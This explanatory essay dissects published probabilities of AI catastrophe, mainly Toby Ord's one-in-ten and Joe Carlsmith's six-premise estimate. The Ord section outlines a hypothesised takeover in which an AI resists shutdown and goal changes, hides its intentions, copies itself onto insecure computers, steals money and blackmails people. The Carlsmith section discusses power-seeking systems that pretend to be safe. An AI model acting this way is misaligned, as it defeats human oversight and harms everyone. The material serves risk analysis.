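# Conditional and unconditional probabilities of AI catastrophe

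## Five things that fix the meaning of a catastrophe probability

Researchers, forecasters and the heads of AI companies have put numbers on the chance that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe for humanity. Such a number is informally called P(doom), where P stands for "the probability of". No such catastrophe has happened, so nobody can calculate its frequency from past cases, as insurers do for house fires. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of dangers from AI, describes each P(doom) as one person's subjective assessment of questions such as how soon advanced AI will arrive and how hard it will be to make safe. No standard method exists for turning those judgements into a figure.

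A catastrophe probability is a credence, or degree of belief. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, takes it to be roughly the credence that an ideally reasonable observer should have given the evidence available now. In his example, if you can't tell whether a cave has a hungry lion in it, the cave is unsafe for the purpose of deciding whether to go in, even if it is empty.

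Published probabilities of AI catastrophe differ partly because people read the evidence differently and partly because they are answering different questions. Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) lists some of the questions that people call p(doom): whether AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, whether it does so within 80 to 200 years, whether we die soon after human-level AI arrives, supposing that it does, and "like 10 other things". Michael Aird collected every such estimate he could find in *Database of existential risk estimates* (2020). When a reader wished the predictions were easier to compare, Aird replied that many of them don't even make clear what is being predicted, and that he would try to fix that first.

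Five things settle which question a figure belongs to:

- the event, meaning the outcome that counts as a catastrophe;
- the condition, meaning whatever the forecaster takes for granted, most often that somebody has built advanced AI;
- the horizon, meaning the date by which the event must happen to count;
- the assumed response, meaning what the forecaster supposes people will do about the danger;
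- the kind of credence, meaning whether the number came out of a model, reflects one person's own reading of the arguments, or is that person's final belief after weighing everything.

A hypothetical forecaster thinks that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work people can, has a 60% chance of being built by 2070 and an 80% chance by 2100. If AGI arrives, she puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% given the safety work she expects people to do, and at 35% if nobody did any safety work beyond today's. She also believes that a catastrophe could not happen without AGI and would follow it quickly. These beliefs are consistent, and she could truthfully give her P(doom) as 12%, 16%, 20%, 21%, 28% or 35%.

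### The event

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential for a good future. Extinction is the first of his four classes. In the second, "permanent stagnation", humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, which is roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that it could feasibly have. In "flawed realisation", humanity reaches maturity in a form that is dismal and beyond repair. In "subsequent ruination", it reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them permanently. An existential catastrophe could therefore leave billions of people alive.

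AI takeover is a different event, in which AI systems permanently take control from humans, whether or not humans die out. Writers on the subject generally count takeover as an existential catastrophe, but an existential catastrophe can also happen without AI taking control. For example, terrorists could use an AI to help design a pandemic that kills everyone. Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so a consistent forecaster can't give extinction a higher probability than existential catastrophe. A forecaster can consistently rate takeover as more or less likely than extinction, because either can happen without the other.

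A reply beneath King's essay shows how people can misunderstand each other when they don't say which event they mean. In its made-up conversation, Alice says her P(doom) is 90%, by which she means humans losing power. She is hardly worried that AI will kill everyone. Bob says his is 5%, by which he means extinction, but he also puts the loss of power at 95% and accepts it in exchange for having AI. Alice concludes that Bob thinks humans will almost certainly stay in charge. They actually expect nearly the same future and disagree about whether it would be acceptable, which isn't clear from their P(doom) figures.

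Two people can also give the same P(doom) while meaning different outcomes. The LessWrong post *taboo p doom* describes one person who has in mind humans being killed for their atoms, and another who is thinking of a slow loss of power in which nobody dies and everyone may even live well, but humanity misses out on nearly all the value the future could have held. Preventing these two outcomes would plausibly take different measures.

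The meaning also depends on which causes count. Another reader asked King whether P(doom) should include catastrophes that have nothing to do with AI. King conceded that this was another source of confusion, since someone could report a high figure because of bioterrorism and a listener could think they were worried about AI. The invented forecaster is estimating the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI.

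### The condition

A conditional probability, written P(C | A) and read "the probability of C given A", is the probability of C assuming A is true. An unconditional probability of C also accounts for the forecaster's uncertainty about whether A is true.

We can picture the forecaster's beliefs as 100 equally likely futures. In 80 of them somebody builds AGI by 2100, and 16 of those 80 end in catastrophe. Her probability of catastrophe given AGI is therefore 16 out of 80, or 20%. Her unconditional probability is the same 16 futures out of all 100, or 16%.

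The general relation is what textbooks call the law of total probability. Let C be the catastrophe, A the building of advanced AI, and T a date:

P(C by T) = P(A by T) × P(C by T | A by T) + P(not A by T) × P(C by T | not A by T)

The first product is the chance that advanced AI has arrived by the date, times the chance of catastrophe by then if it has. The second is the chance that it has not arrived, times the chance of catastrophe by then if it has not. The total is the sum of the two products because advanced AI either has or has not arrived by the date. The forecaster's second product is zero because she thinks catastrophe requires AGI. Her probability of catastrophe is therefore 60% × 20% = 12% by 2070 and 80% × 20% = 16% by 2100.

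If catastrophe requires advanced AI (A), the unconditional probability of catastrophe by date T is the conditional probability multiplied by P(A by T). Because P(A by T) is at most 1, the conditional figure cannot be lower than the unconditional one for the same date. The two are equal if the forecaster is certain that advanced AI will arrive by T, or if she thinks the catastrophe is impossible. Otherwise, the less likely she thinks advanced AI is by T, the larger the ratio between them. A forecaster who gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2100 would have a conditional figure ten times her unconditional one.

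Not everyone would agree that the second product is zero. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, argue that AI can become a source of existential risk without being human-level, general or superintelligent. If the forecaster accepted this and put the chance of catastrophe at 5% in futures that reach 2100 without AGI, she would add 20% × 5%, or one percentage point, and her unconditional probability would rise from 16% to 17%. Her figure given AGI would still be higher. The unconditional probability is a weighted average of the two conditional ones, so it always lies between them, and it is lower than the figure given AGI as long as futures with AGI are more dangerous than those without it.

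The probability of catastrophe given AGI is guaranteed to be at least as high as the unconditional probability only if the catastrophe requires AGI. It can be lower if the event covers catastrophes from every cause. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) argues that a superintelligence (an AI much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field) could remove most other existential risks if it had good goals. Someone who accepted that might put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% in futures with AGI and 30% in futures without it. If they also put the chance of AGI at 80%, their unconditional probability would be 16% + 6% = 22%, which is higher than their 20% given AGI.

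The meaning of a catastrophe probability also depends on how A is defined. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the term used in the AI Impacts surveys, means unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's "APS system" is an AI with advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Writers also define "AGI" differently. A more demanding definition makes A less likely by a given date but may well make catastrophe given A more likely, so one person's probability of A can't automatically be combined with another person's probability of catastrophe given A. CSER's *Key concepts*, a guide to a database of risk estimates from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, advises against combining estimates without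 carefully reviewing all the ways they might interact.

### The horizon

A probability of catastrophe "by 2100" is cumulative, meaning it covers the whole period from now until that date. Any future in which the catastrophe has happened by 2070 is also one in which it has happened by 2100, so a forecaster's figure for 2100 cannot be smaller than the figure she gives for 2070 at the same time. She may well lower her 2100 figure next year if she learns something reassuring.

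How the cumulative probability of a catastrophe grows over time depends on the kind of risk. The Effective Altruism Forum's page on *State vs. step risk*, which traces the distinction to Bostrom, defines a state risk as one that comes with being in a particular state and a step risk as one that comes with moving into a new state. Asteroids are a state risk. Unless somebody learns to deflect them, each further year adds a little to the chance that a large one hits the Earth. With a constant risk of r a year, the cumulative probability after n years is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. At one in a thousand a year, that comes to 4.9% after fifty years, 9.5% after a hundred and 63% after a thousand.

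A step risk does not generally grow with the length of the transition. McAleese classes superintelligent AI as a step risk. The cumulative risk would increase sharply soon after the first such system appeared and would probably then stop rising, either because the catastrophe had happened or because a well-behaved superintelligence could prevent any others.

The forecaster also sees AGI as a step risk, but her curve has no visible spike because she doesn't know when the step will come. In each possible future, the danger passes quickly. Averaged across those futures, her probability of catastrophe by a given date is one fifth of her probability of AGI by that date. Between 2070 and 2100, the chance of AGI rises by 20 points and the chance of catastrophe by 4. Extending the horizon by a thousand years could add at most 4 more points, because her total would be 20% even if AGI were certain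 to arrive. Someone who expected the harm to build up through many smaller disruptions, with no single moment of danger, would be treating AI as a state risk, and their total would keep rising.

These figures depend partly on her belief that catastrophe would follow AGI quickly. If it instead took ten years, and she put AGI by 2060 at 50%, her unconditional figure for 2070 would drop from 12% to 10%, because a catastrophe by 2070 would need AGI by 2060. The figure given AGI by 2070 would be 10% ÷ 60%, or about 17%, because in some futures AGI would arrive too late for catastrophe to follow by 2070. "Given AGI, 20%" with no date attached and "given AGI by 2070, 17% by 2070" would both describe her view. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of King's essay says such distinctions matter little in the classic scenario, where a sudden leap in ability leaves one AI dominant, because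 nearly all of the risk then falls in the first few years after AGI. The commenter adds that people now worry about a wider range of threats.

Conditional figures can fall as the horizon moves out, but unconditional ones cannot. McAleese argues that a later arrival gives people more time to work on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Suppose the forecaster agreed, and put the chance of catastrophe at 20% if AGI comes by 2070 but only 10% if it comes between 2070 and 2100. Her unconditional figure for 2100 would be 60% × 20% + 20% × 10% = 14%, up from 12% for 2070. Dividing by the 80% chance of AGI by 2100 gives a conditional figure of 17.5%, down from 20%.

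People who are pessimistic about AI can also give a low probability of catastrophe if the horizon is short. A second commenter on the Forum's copy of King's essay describes people who doubt that current language models will lead to AGI but think real AGI would be hard to align. They can consistently give a low P(doom) for 2030 and a high one for 2100.

### The assumed response

Climate scientists have settled terms for this part of the problem. In the definition that the JRC's *Climate projection* page takes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (the United Nations' climate-science body), a climate projection differs from a prediction because it depends on an assumed emissions scenario, which may or may not come about. The panel's glossary, in IPCC (2014), describes baseline scenarios, which assume no measures against warming beyond those that governments have already adopted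 or plan to adopt. These scenarios are intended to show where emissions would go on that assumption, so that people can compare other scenarios with them, and not to forecast emissions.

The forecaster's 35% is a baseline in this sense. It is her probability of catastrophe given AGI if people hold safety work at today's level. This differs slightly from the probability she would give on learning that the work had stayed low, since the reasons for the neglect might themselves be evidence of higher risk. Her 20% is closer to a prediction, at least about safety work, because it allows for the work she expects people to do, but it still assumes AGI. If the missing safety work does not affect when AGI arrives, her beliefs give six probabilities.

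| Question | Calculation | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2070, with the safety work she expects | 60% × 20% | 12% |
| Catastrophe by 2100, with the safety work she expects | 80% × 20% | 16% |
| Catastrophe given AGI, with the safety work she expects | stated directly | 20% |
| Catastrophe by 2070, with no further safety work | 60% × 35% | 21% |
| Catastrophe by 2100, with no further safety work | 80% × 35% | 28% |
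| Catastrophe given AGI, with no further safety work | stated directly | 35% |

The 20% is conditional on AGI, while the 21% is unconditional and includes a 40% chance that there is no AGI by 2070. A conditional figure cannot be lower than the unconditional one if both are based on the same assumed response, but these two are based on different responses. The conditional figure based on the same response as the 21% is 35%.

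The meaning of "no further safety work" or "today's level of effort" also depends on when the forecast was made. Baselines from different years include different amounts of safety work, even if their wording is identical.

Most people who quote a P(doom) don't say what response to the risk they are assuming. Another commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of King's essay calls this the crucial ambiguity, because P(doom) might be a lot lower under effective global regulation than if nobody does anything. The commenter adds that quoting a bare number encourages fatalism, as though the risk were a constant of nature like Planck's. That seems right about the bare number. An unconditional forecast averages over the responses the forecaster expects, but a listener can't tell from the number what those are.

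### The kind of credence

Two figures can agree on event, condition, horizon and response and still be different sorts of belief. The plainest sort is the model-derived estimate, a number that somebody calculates from a stated set of steps or parameters. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that every such number has a hidden condition, which is that the argument behind it is sound. They write X for the catastrophe and use the law of total probability again, this time with the soundness of the argument as the condition:

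P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | unsound) × P(unsound)

Ord and colleagues consider a report that puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion. If the chance that the report is flawed is one in a thousand, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is also one in a thousand, then the possibility of a flaw adds one in a million to the chance of disaster. That is a thousand times the report's own figure, so nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. Ord and colleagues don't think flaws are rare. They cite an analysis of a large biomedical database suggesting that between one paper in a thousand and one in a hundred would be retracted if every journal got the scrutiny that the top ones get. They treat a field's retraction rate as a lower bound on its rate of serious flaws.

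By their account, the correction matters much less for moderate probabilities, and might change 10% to 10.001%. That holds only if the chance of a flaw in the argument is tiny. The odds that an argument about machines nobody has built yet is sound can hardly be a thousand to one, and with a more realistic chance of a flaw the correction is large again. Doubt about the argument nearly always raises a minute probability, because almost any other value is higher, but it can raise or lower a moderate one. Suppose the forecaster's 20% had come straight from a model that she thinks is 70% likely to be sound. If she would say 10% if the model were wrong, her overall probability is 17%. If she would say 40%, it is 26%.

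An independent impression is what a person would believe from their own reading of the arguments, before giving any weight to the fact that others disagree. An all-things-considered credence is what the person believes after weighing everything, including doubts about their model and the views of others. Bostrom likewise writes that the final probability must account for how error-prone the first assessment was.

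All of the forecaster's figures are all-things-considered credences. If her 60% for AGI by 2070 were an all-things-considered credence but her 20% were raw output from a model, the 12% she got by multiplying them would be neither her final belief nor the model's result.

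## Toby Ord's one in ten for the next hundred years

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, estimates the chance that each of the large threats to humanity's future will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. He gives unaligned AI, which roughly means AI whose goals conflict with human values, a chance of about one in ten. His total for all causes is about one in six, so AI makes up about three fifths of it. He gives engineered pandemics one in thirty, and nuclear war and climate change one in a thousand each.

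Ord's one in ten is an unconditional probability. He has already allowed for the possibility that nobody builds an AI capable of causing a catastrophe, and for the efforts he expects people to make to prevent one.

### From one in two to one in ten

Ord broke the figure into two estimates when Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) interviewed him about the book in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. He thinks there is about a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity in the next hundred years. If they do, he thinks humanity has an 80% chance of keeping control of its future through the transition and a 20% chance of losing it.

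P(catastrophe by about 2120) = 50% × 20% = 10%

Ord's probability of catastrophe given AI that surpasses humanity is therefore 20%, and this is the figure to compare with other people's estimates that assume advanced AI.

The 50% is Ord's rough reading of expert opinion. He started from a 2016 survey of more than 300 machine-learning researchers, who on average gave a 50% chance that AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061. In the pages of his book reprinted in the LessWrong post *The best way so far to explain AI risk*, he warns that such answers show what experts find plausible but are a poor guide to when AGI will arrive. In *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control*, a magazine article from the same year as the book, he takes them to mean that AGI is more likely than not within a century. The researchers' average would be well above 50% by 2120, since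 it reaches 50% some sixty years earlier. Someone who raised the chance of arrival to 75% and kept Ord's 20% would get 15%.

Ord's argument for the 20% starts from the fact that humans, unlike chimpanzees, control their own future, and that they do so because of their intelligence. If we build something that surpasses us in almost every domain, he argues, we should expect to lose that control unless we have a very good plan for keeping it. He thinks the existing plans are poor. One leading approach in 2020 was reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to do whatever earns it reward. Human values are too complex for anyone to write down as a reward function, and researchers can't yet infer them fully from how people behave, so the agent would get a flawed copy of our values. A sufficiently intelligent agent would then have reason to avoid being switched off, to stop people changing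 its goals, to gather resources, and to hide all this until people could no longer resist.

He also sketches how such a system might take over. It could hide thousands of copies of itself on insecure computers, hijack millions more, steal money, and pay or blackmail people to act for it. Criminals have already done each of these things. Ord says the last stage, in which the AI goes from the power of a criminal gang to power over the world, is more speculative.

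Catastrophe could be avoided if researchers solve the problems one by one, or if the field moves to a kind of AI in which they don't arise. Ord argues that fear of being destroyed wouldn't necessarily stop people from building dangerous AI, because the people who go ahead will be those who don't believe in the danger, and someone who did believe in a 10% risk might still take it to reap most of the benefits. He doesn't give probabilities for any of these points, so a reader can't recompute the 20% from them. He calls the case for AI risk the most speculative case for a major risk in the book.

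### What would count, and by when

Ord, like Bostrom, counts more than extinction as an existential catastrophe. He includes any destruction of humanity's long-term potential, such as a permanent collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia. He says explicitly that an AI takeover need not cause extinction. Humanity might survive in a future that depended on how a few people had set up the system.

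He adds that with luck this future could be good or decent, so his event differs slightly from AI takeover. The 20% in his calculation is the chance that humanity loses control of its future, but he describes the resulting 10% as the chance of losing control "in a negative way". The two descriptions are consistent only if he thinks lucky takeovers are too rare to matter.

The figure covers the loss of humanity's potential, not only extinction. Wiblin mistakenly introduced the table in the interview as Ord's estimates of the chance of human extinction, but Ord answered in terms of humanity failing to get through the century "with our potential intact". His figure for extinction from unaligned AI could therefore be well below 10%.

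Ord is clearer about which outcome his one in ten covers than about which causes. He writes that he concentrates on an AI seizing control because he finds it the most plausible route, but he also mentions two other threats, a gradual handover of power to AI systems and the deliberate misuse of very powerful ones. His table has only one entry for AI. If that entry leaves out misuse, and misuse is a serious risk, then his total probability of an existential catastrophe from AI is higher than one in ten. In the interview, he describes the danger as losing charge of the future to something more intelligent, which fits a takeover or a gradual handover better than misuse.

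Ord's hundred years run from 2020 to about 2120, but he also says "this century" when he talks, so it is natural to assume he means 2100. How far his figure for 2100 would fall below 10% depends on the chance he gives to AI arriving between 2100 and 2120. If that period accounts for 5 of the 50 percentage points he gives to AI arriving within the hundred years, the figure for 2100 would be 9%. The estimate is too rough for that difference to matter.

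Ord also dates a catastrophe to the point of no return, when humanity loses its potential, even if the deaths come later. Other forecasters may not. In his example of an asteroid, that point is the last moment when we could still have launched a mission to deflect it or begun to store enough food. If an AI took control for good in 2110 and humanity died out in 2150, Ord would count the catastrophe as falling within his hundred years, but a forecaster who went by the date of the deaths would not.

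### The response Ord is counting on

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that his one in six is "not a business as usual estimate." If people carried on mostly ignoring these risks while their technological power grew, he would put the total at about one in three. He compares the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun. He thinks we will probably remove one before anyone pulls the trigger, and could remove more or less both if we made a serious effort.

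Ord expects people to respond because he thinks that, as AI and engineered pandemics come closer, there will be signs of their power that nobody can ignore and near misses that frighten people into action. He also hopes that those who already worry about these risks will persuade others sooner. His one in ten therefore includes a forecast about politics as well as technology, and someone who shared his view of the technology but doubted that governments would act on a near miss should give a higher figure.

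Ord did not make the business-as-usual number his main estimate because he found business as usual hard to define. When Koehler asked whether it meant continuing with roughly what we do now, as opposed to doing nothing at all, Ord agreed, but said that trends could either stay at their present level or continue on their present course. These assumptions are very different for a young field like AI safety research, which might be many times larger in thirty years if it kept growing. An unconditional probability avoids the problem, although Ord admitted that it is awkward to forecast whether people will take your own advice. He still wondered whether one in three should "in some sense" be the headline, because it shows how much risk there is to remove.

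Ord doesn't divide the one in three among the separate risks, so he has not given a business-as-usual figure for AI in these remarks. In the book he writes only that his estimates would have been substantially higher on that assumption. The total doubles under business as usual, but the 10% for AI may not. Doubling it would give 20%, which readers could easily confuse with his probability of catastrophe given advanced AI. That probability is also 20%, but it assumes that advanced AI arrives rather than business as usual.

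The total of one in three doesn't justify doubling Ord's figure for AI. Risks other than AI make up about 7 of the 17 percentage points in his one in six. If the response he expects reduced only those risks, the business-as-usual figure for AI would still be 10%. If it reduced only the risk from AI, the figure would be about 27%. Any figure in between is consistent with a total of one in three, provided the response makes none of the risks worse. Ord names AI as one of the two areas where he expects people to wake up, so his own business-as-usual figure would presumably be above 10%.

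### An order of magnitude

In the body of the book, Ord tries to report numbers that scientists can defend, such as the chance that an asteroid more than ten kilometres across will hit the Earth. He lists his own subjective estimates separately, in the table. He told Wiblin and colleagues that readers wouldn't have to accept his numbers because of his arguments, but that it would have been almost irresponsible to write a book about these risks without saying whether "serious" meant one in a million or something much higher.

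The 10% is therefore Ord's personal judgement. He offers 50% × 20% as a way of looking at a figure he already holds, not as a model that produced it. The figure isn't a survey result either, because the researchers supplied only the starting point for the 50%. It is closer to an all-things-considered credence than to an independent impression, because he began from what the experts thought. In the book, he takes the probability of an existential catastrophe to be the credence that the best evidence supports, much as Bostrom does.

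In the caption to the table, Ord warns that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. For AI, that means a range of about 3% to 30%.

One criticism is that this band is much too narrow. Astronomers have found nearly all of the largest asteroids near the Earth and plotted their paths. There is no comparable evidence about machines that don't exist yet, so it is hard to see how anyone could be sure of even the order of magnitude of the risk from AI. The right figure can't be more than ten times Ord's, because that would be certainty, but it could be a hundredth of his.

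The factor of three could be read as how far Ord could easily imagine new evidence moving him, since a credence isn't a measurement and has no true frequency to miss, but one can still ask why evidence about something so uncertain shouldn't move him further. Ord gives a better answer in the book, where he says that he and a sceptic who puts the risk at one in a hundred are not so far apart, because it wouldn't take much evidence to move someone from one figure to the other. Moving from one in ten to one in a hundred changes the odds from 1:9 to 1:99, a factor of eleven, so evidence eleven times as likely if there will be no catastrophe as if there will be one would be enough. He adds that either figure would make AI a key global priority.

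That seems a good answer for someone deciding whether the danger deserves attention. It helps less when people use the 10% in further calculations. If the AI estimate were one in a hundred, Ord's total for existential risk would fall from about 17% to about 8%.

### What Ord has said since

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord repeated the one in ten and said that none of his numbers had "moved that far". He called the picture for AI mixed. When he wrote the book, the most advanced systems were game-playing agents that learned to beat any opponent, and an agent of that sort carried out the takeover he described. By 2024 the most advanced systems were language models, which are not inherently agents, though people can build agents out of them, so his old scenario no longer applied directly. Language models have also absorbed so much human writing that the difficulty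 is now making an AI care about human values rather than teaching it what they are.

However, he thought the race between AI companies had become more dangerous. Language models need enormous computing power, which made once cautious laboratories dependent on corporate partners who wanted products quickly. By 2023, Microsoft and Google were competing directly. He welcomed the new interest from governments, including the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, which 28 countries and the European Union signed in 2023. He did not think the overall risk had clearly risen or fallen.

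Ord rounds his estimates, usually to the nearest factor of ten, so his view could shift by several percentage points without changing the published figure. The unchanged one in ten is therefore only weak evidence that his level of concern stayed the same.

His forecast of when advanced AI will arrive shows more clearly what may have changed. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), recorded on 2 July 2026, he gave 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, meaning systems that could take over the world if they wanted to and that have at least doubled the speed of scientific and technological progress. He stressed that nobody knows when it will arrive, and that he couldn't rule out its arrival within nine months. A median of 2038 means a 50% chance within about twelve years, whereas in 2020 he gave about the same chance over a whole century.

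If Ord still put the chance of catastrophe given such AI at 20%, AI that arrived by 2038 would alone contribute 10 percentage points. His figure for 2120 would be between 10% and 20%, depending on how likely he thinks AI is to arrive after 2038. This calculation combines two statements he made six years apart about differently defined systems, and he may have changed his mind about the 20%. An earlier arrival would raise that number by leaving less time to prepare. But he also told Wiblin that the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, and that moral norms against the most reckless research could do more than most people in AI expect.

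## Joe Carlsmith's six-step estimate for 2070

Joe Carlsmith was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, when he wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He splits one route to existential catastrophe into six premises. Unlike Ord, he gives each premise a probability, then multiplies them. In April 2021 the result was about 5% by 2070. A year later he put the risk above 10%.

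Carlsmith picked 2070 because he and many of his readers, or their children, should live to see whether the premises come true. The main argument doesn't depend on the year.

### The six premises

Carlsmith worries about one kind of AI, the APS system. It outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power today, such as scientific research, political strategy, engineering or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans to achieve its objectives, and its model of the world is accurate enough to show what it would gain from power over people. Like Ord, Carlsmith thinks such a system would probably have a reason to seek power if its objectives were wrong.

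Each premise takes the ones before it as given, and all six must come true by 2070:

1. People are able to build APS systems and can afford to (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will, but that still look attractive enough to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and do a great deal of damage, say more than a trillion dollars' worth in total (65%).
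5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%).

65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 5%

Carlsmith's 65% for feasibility comes from his own forecast of AI progress, which he doesn't defend in the report, and he invites readers to substitute their own number. His main doubt about the incentives is that the work people want done may not require planning or strategic awareness, even where it seems to. Collections of narrow systems might do that work instead.

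Carlsmith finds the alignment premise much harder to judge. He expects it to be very difficult to build an APS system that would never seek power in unintended ways under any circumstances. But the premise concerns only how a system would behave in the circumstances it actually meets. Its makers can restrict its abilities and its circumstances, and fifty years is a long time for research. A dangerous system must also look good enough to deploy. It could do so by pretending to be safe, but he calls this "a fairly specific behavior" and expects people to be on the lookout for it. Its makers might also deploy it because it is very profitable, or because they fear that a competitor will go first.

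Carlsmith thinks serious failures are likely if safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones and the dangerous ones are tempting. He puts the probability at 65% rather than higher because he expects smaller failures to come first and act as warnings, and because companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid losses on that scale.

Losing control for good is a much bigger step than a trillion dollars in damage, which is only about six times what Hurricane Katrina caused. Carlsmith points out that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, and he thinks a frightening enough AI failure could lead to large-scale bans on some AI systems. But a world that had already let things go that far would be in a dire position, and he puts the chance that it fails to recover at 40%. He gives a 5% chance that losing power to AI would not be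 an existential catastrophe, since the AIs might go on to create a good future.

The 5% is an unconditional probability, because the chance that APS systems become feasible is one of the six factors. It assumes the response that Carlsmith expects, since his probabilities for the premises reflect his views on warnings, regulation and competition. It excludes existential catastrophes in which AI empowers the wrong people, and those in which misaligned AI does its damage without seeking power. The last premise gives the probability that an AI takeover would be an existential catastrophe, so the first five multiply to Carlsmith's probability of a takeover by this route, 5.4%.

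### Taking more for granted

To get a conditional probability from the six premises, we drop the ones we want to assume and multiply the rest.

| Assumed to be true by 2070 | Calculation | Catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% | 5% |
| APS systems are feasible | 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% | 8% |
| There are also strong incentives to build them | 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% | 10% |
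| Safe ones are also much harder to build | 65% × 40% × 95% | 25% |
| Deployed ones have also done a trillion dollars of damage | 40% × 95% | 38% |

All five figures express the same beliefs. The 8% and the 10% look like Carlsmith's P(doom) given AGI, but neither is.

The 8% is conditional only on people being able to build APS systems. Carlsmith gives a 20% chance that, even then, they would have no strong incentive to do so. The 10% is also conditional on there being a strong incentive, so it is closer to the risk given that these systems exist. But an APS system isn't necessarily AGI. An AI that beat the best humans at hacking and persuasion could qualify while being unable to do most office jobs. Conversely, a set of specialised programs might together do nearly all cognitive work without forming an APS system.

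Both figures include only catastrophes that happen by 2070. If APS systems became feasible in 2066, for example, a catastrophe would count only if it happened within the next four years. A probability of catastrophe given AGI, with no date attached, would also include later ones. Both figures are also limited to catastrophes that come about through all six premises, whereas someone asking about doom given AGI probably wants to include AI-assisted dictators and pandemics.

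Carlsmith notes that his numbers are specific to 2070 and would be higher for later dates or when "conditioning on the development of sufficiently advanced systems". He doesn't say how much higher.

Ord's 10% is twice Carlsmith's 5%, and the extra fifty years in Ord's period don't fully explain the difference. Ord gave only a 50% chance that anyone would create something more intelligent than humanity by about 2120, while Carlsmith gave 65% for feasible APS systems by 2070. An APS system is a lower bar, so they may not disagree about the technology. They do seem to disagree about the chance of catastrophe once it arrives, which Ord puts at 20%, while Carlsmith's nearest figures are 8% and 10%. Part of that gap comes from Carlsmith's earlier cut-off and narrower definition of the event.

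### From the product to a belief

Carlsmith says he would probably add a percentage point or two to the product for catastrophes from power-seeking AI that don't fit all the premises. For example, someone might build a dangerous APS system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or accidentally deploy one that didn't look attractive to deploy. That makes his overall figure 6% or 7%, though he calls the adjustment unprincipled and says that differences this small are within the noise of his estimate.

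When Carlsmith assigned low and high probabilities to each premise, the product ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. Drawing each premise's probability at random from a range gives a narrower spread. His central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

Carlsmith's 5% already makes some allowance for two general doubts he had about his argument. The argument describes a very specific way for the future to go, and in his experience such visions usually turn out wrong. Also, the people he discussed it with most were his friends and colleagues, who tended to be already worried about AI. He says he tried "hazily" to account for both doubts in the premises themselves, so the individual probabilities are already partly all-things-considered credences. Anyone who lowers the 5% because it came from a speculative model may therefore be counting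 the same doubt twice.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his probability of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 had risen above 10%. He gave no new numbers for the premises. With his original numbers, becoming certain that APS systems would be feasible would have raised the product only to 8%, and becoming certain about the incentives as well would have raised it to just under 10%. So he must have become more worried about one of the later premises, or about scenarios that the premises leave out.

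Carlsmith may have raised his probability of disempowerment. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sent him a long critique and published it with Carlsmith's replies as *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. In one reply, Carlsmith says he has been thinking about revising the disempowerment premise, because AI that does a trillion dollars of damage may be more likely to take over than he had allowed. Raising that premise from 40% to 80% would double the product of the six probabilities to just over 10%.

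### The multi-stage fallacy

Carlsmith lists three ways a long chain of conditional probabilities can mislead. People may find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so they treat the later ones as less connected to them than they are. They may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the estimate. The conclusion can also be true even if some premises are false. Critics call reaching a low estimate this way the multi-stage fallacy or, in the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's version, the multiple-stage fallacy.

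Nate Soares thinks Carlsmith committed the multiple-stage fallacy. He argues that anyone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will get an answer near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. That is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. Soares thinks later steps should often get much higher probabilities than people give them, because whatever made the early steps come true is probably still at work. He illustrates the error with the statistician Nate Silver, who broke Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into stages and gave him little chance. A candidate who has survived the first few stages is probably a stronger campaigner than people thought, and should be expected to survive the rest.

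To check his six-step estimate, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises: APS systems are feasible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than tempting but dangerous ones (35%), and the dangerous ones cause an existential catastrophe (20%). The product is still about 5%, but that isn't strong evidence for the original estimate, because he chose the new numbers to be consistent with the old ones and admits he had got used to thinking in six steps. He also reversed the premises, estimating the chance that each danger would fail to appear, and got about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

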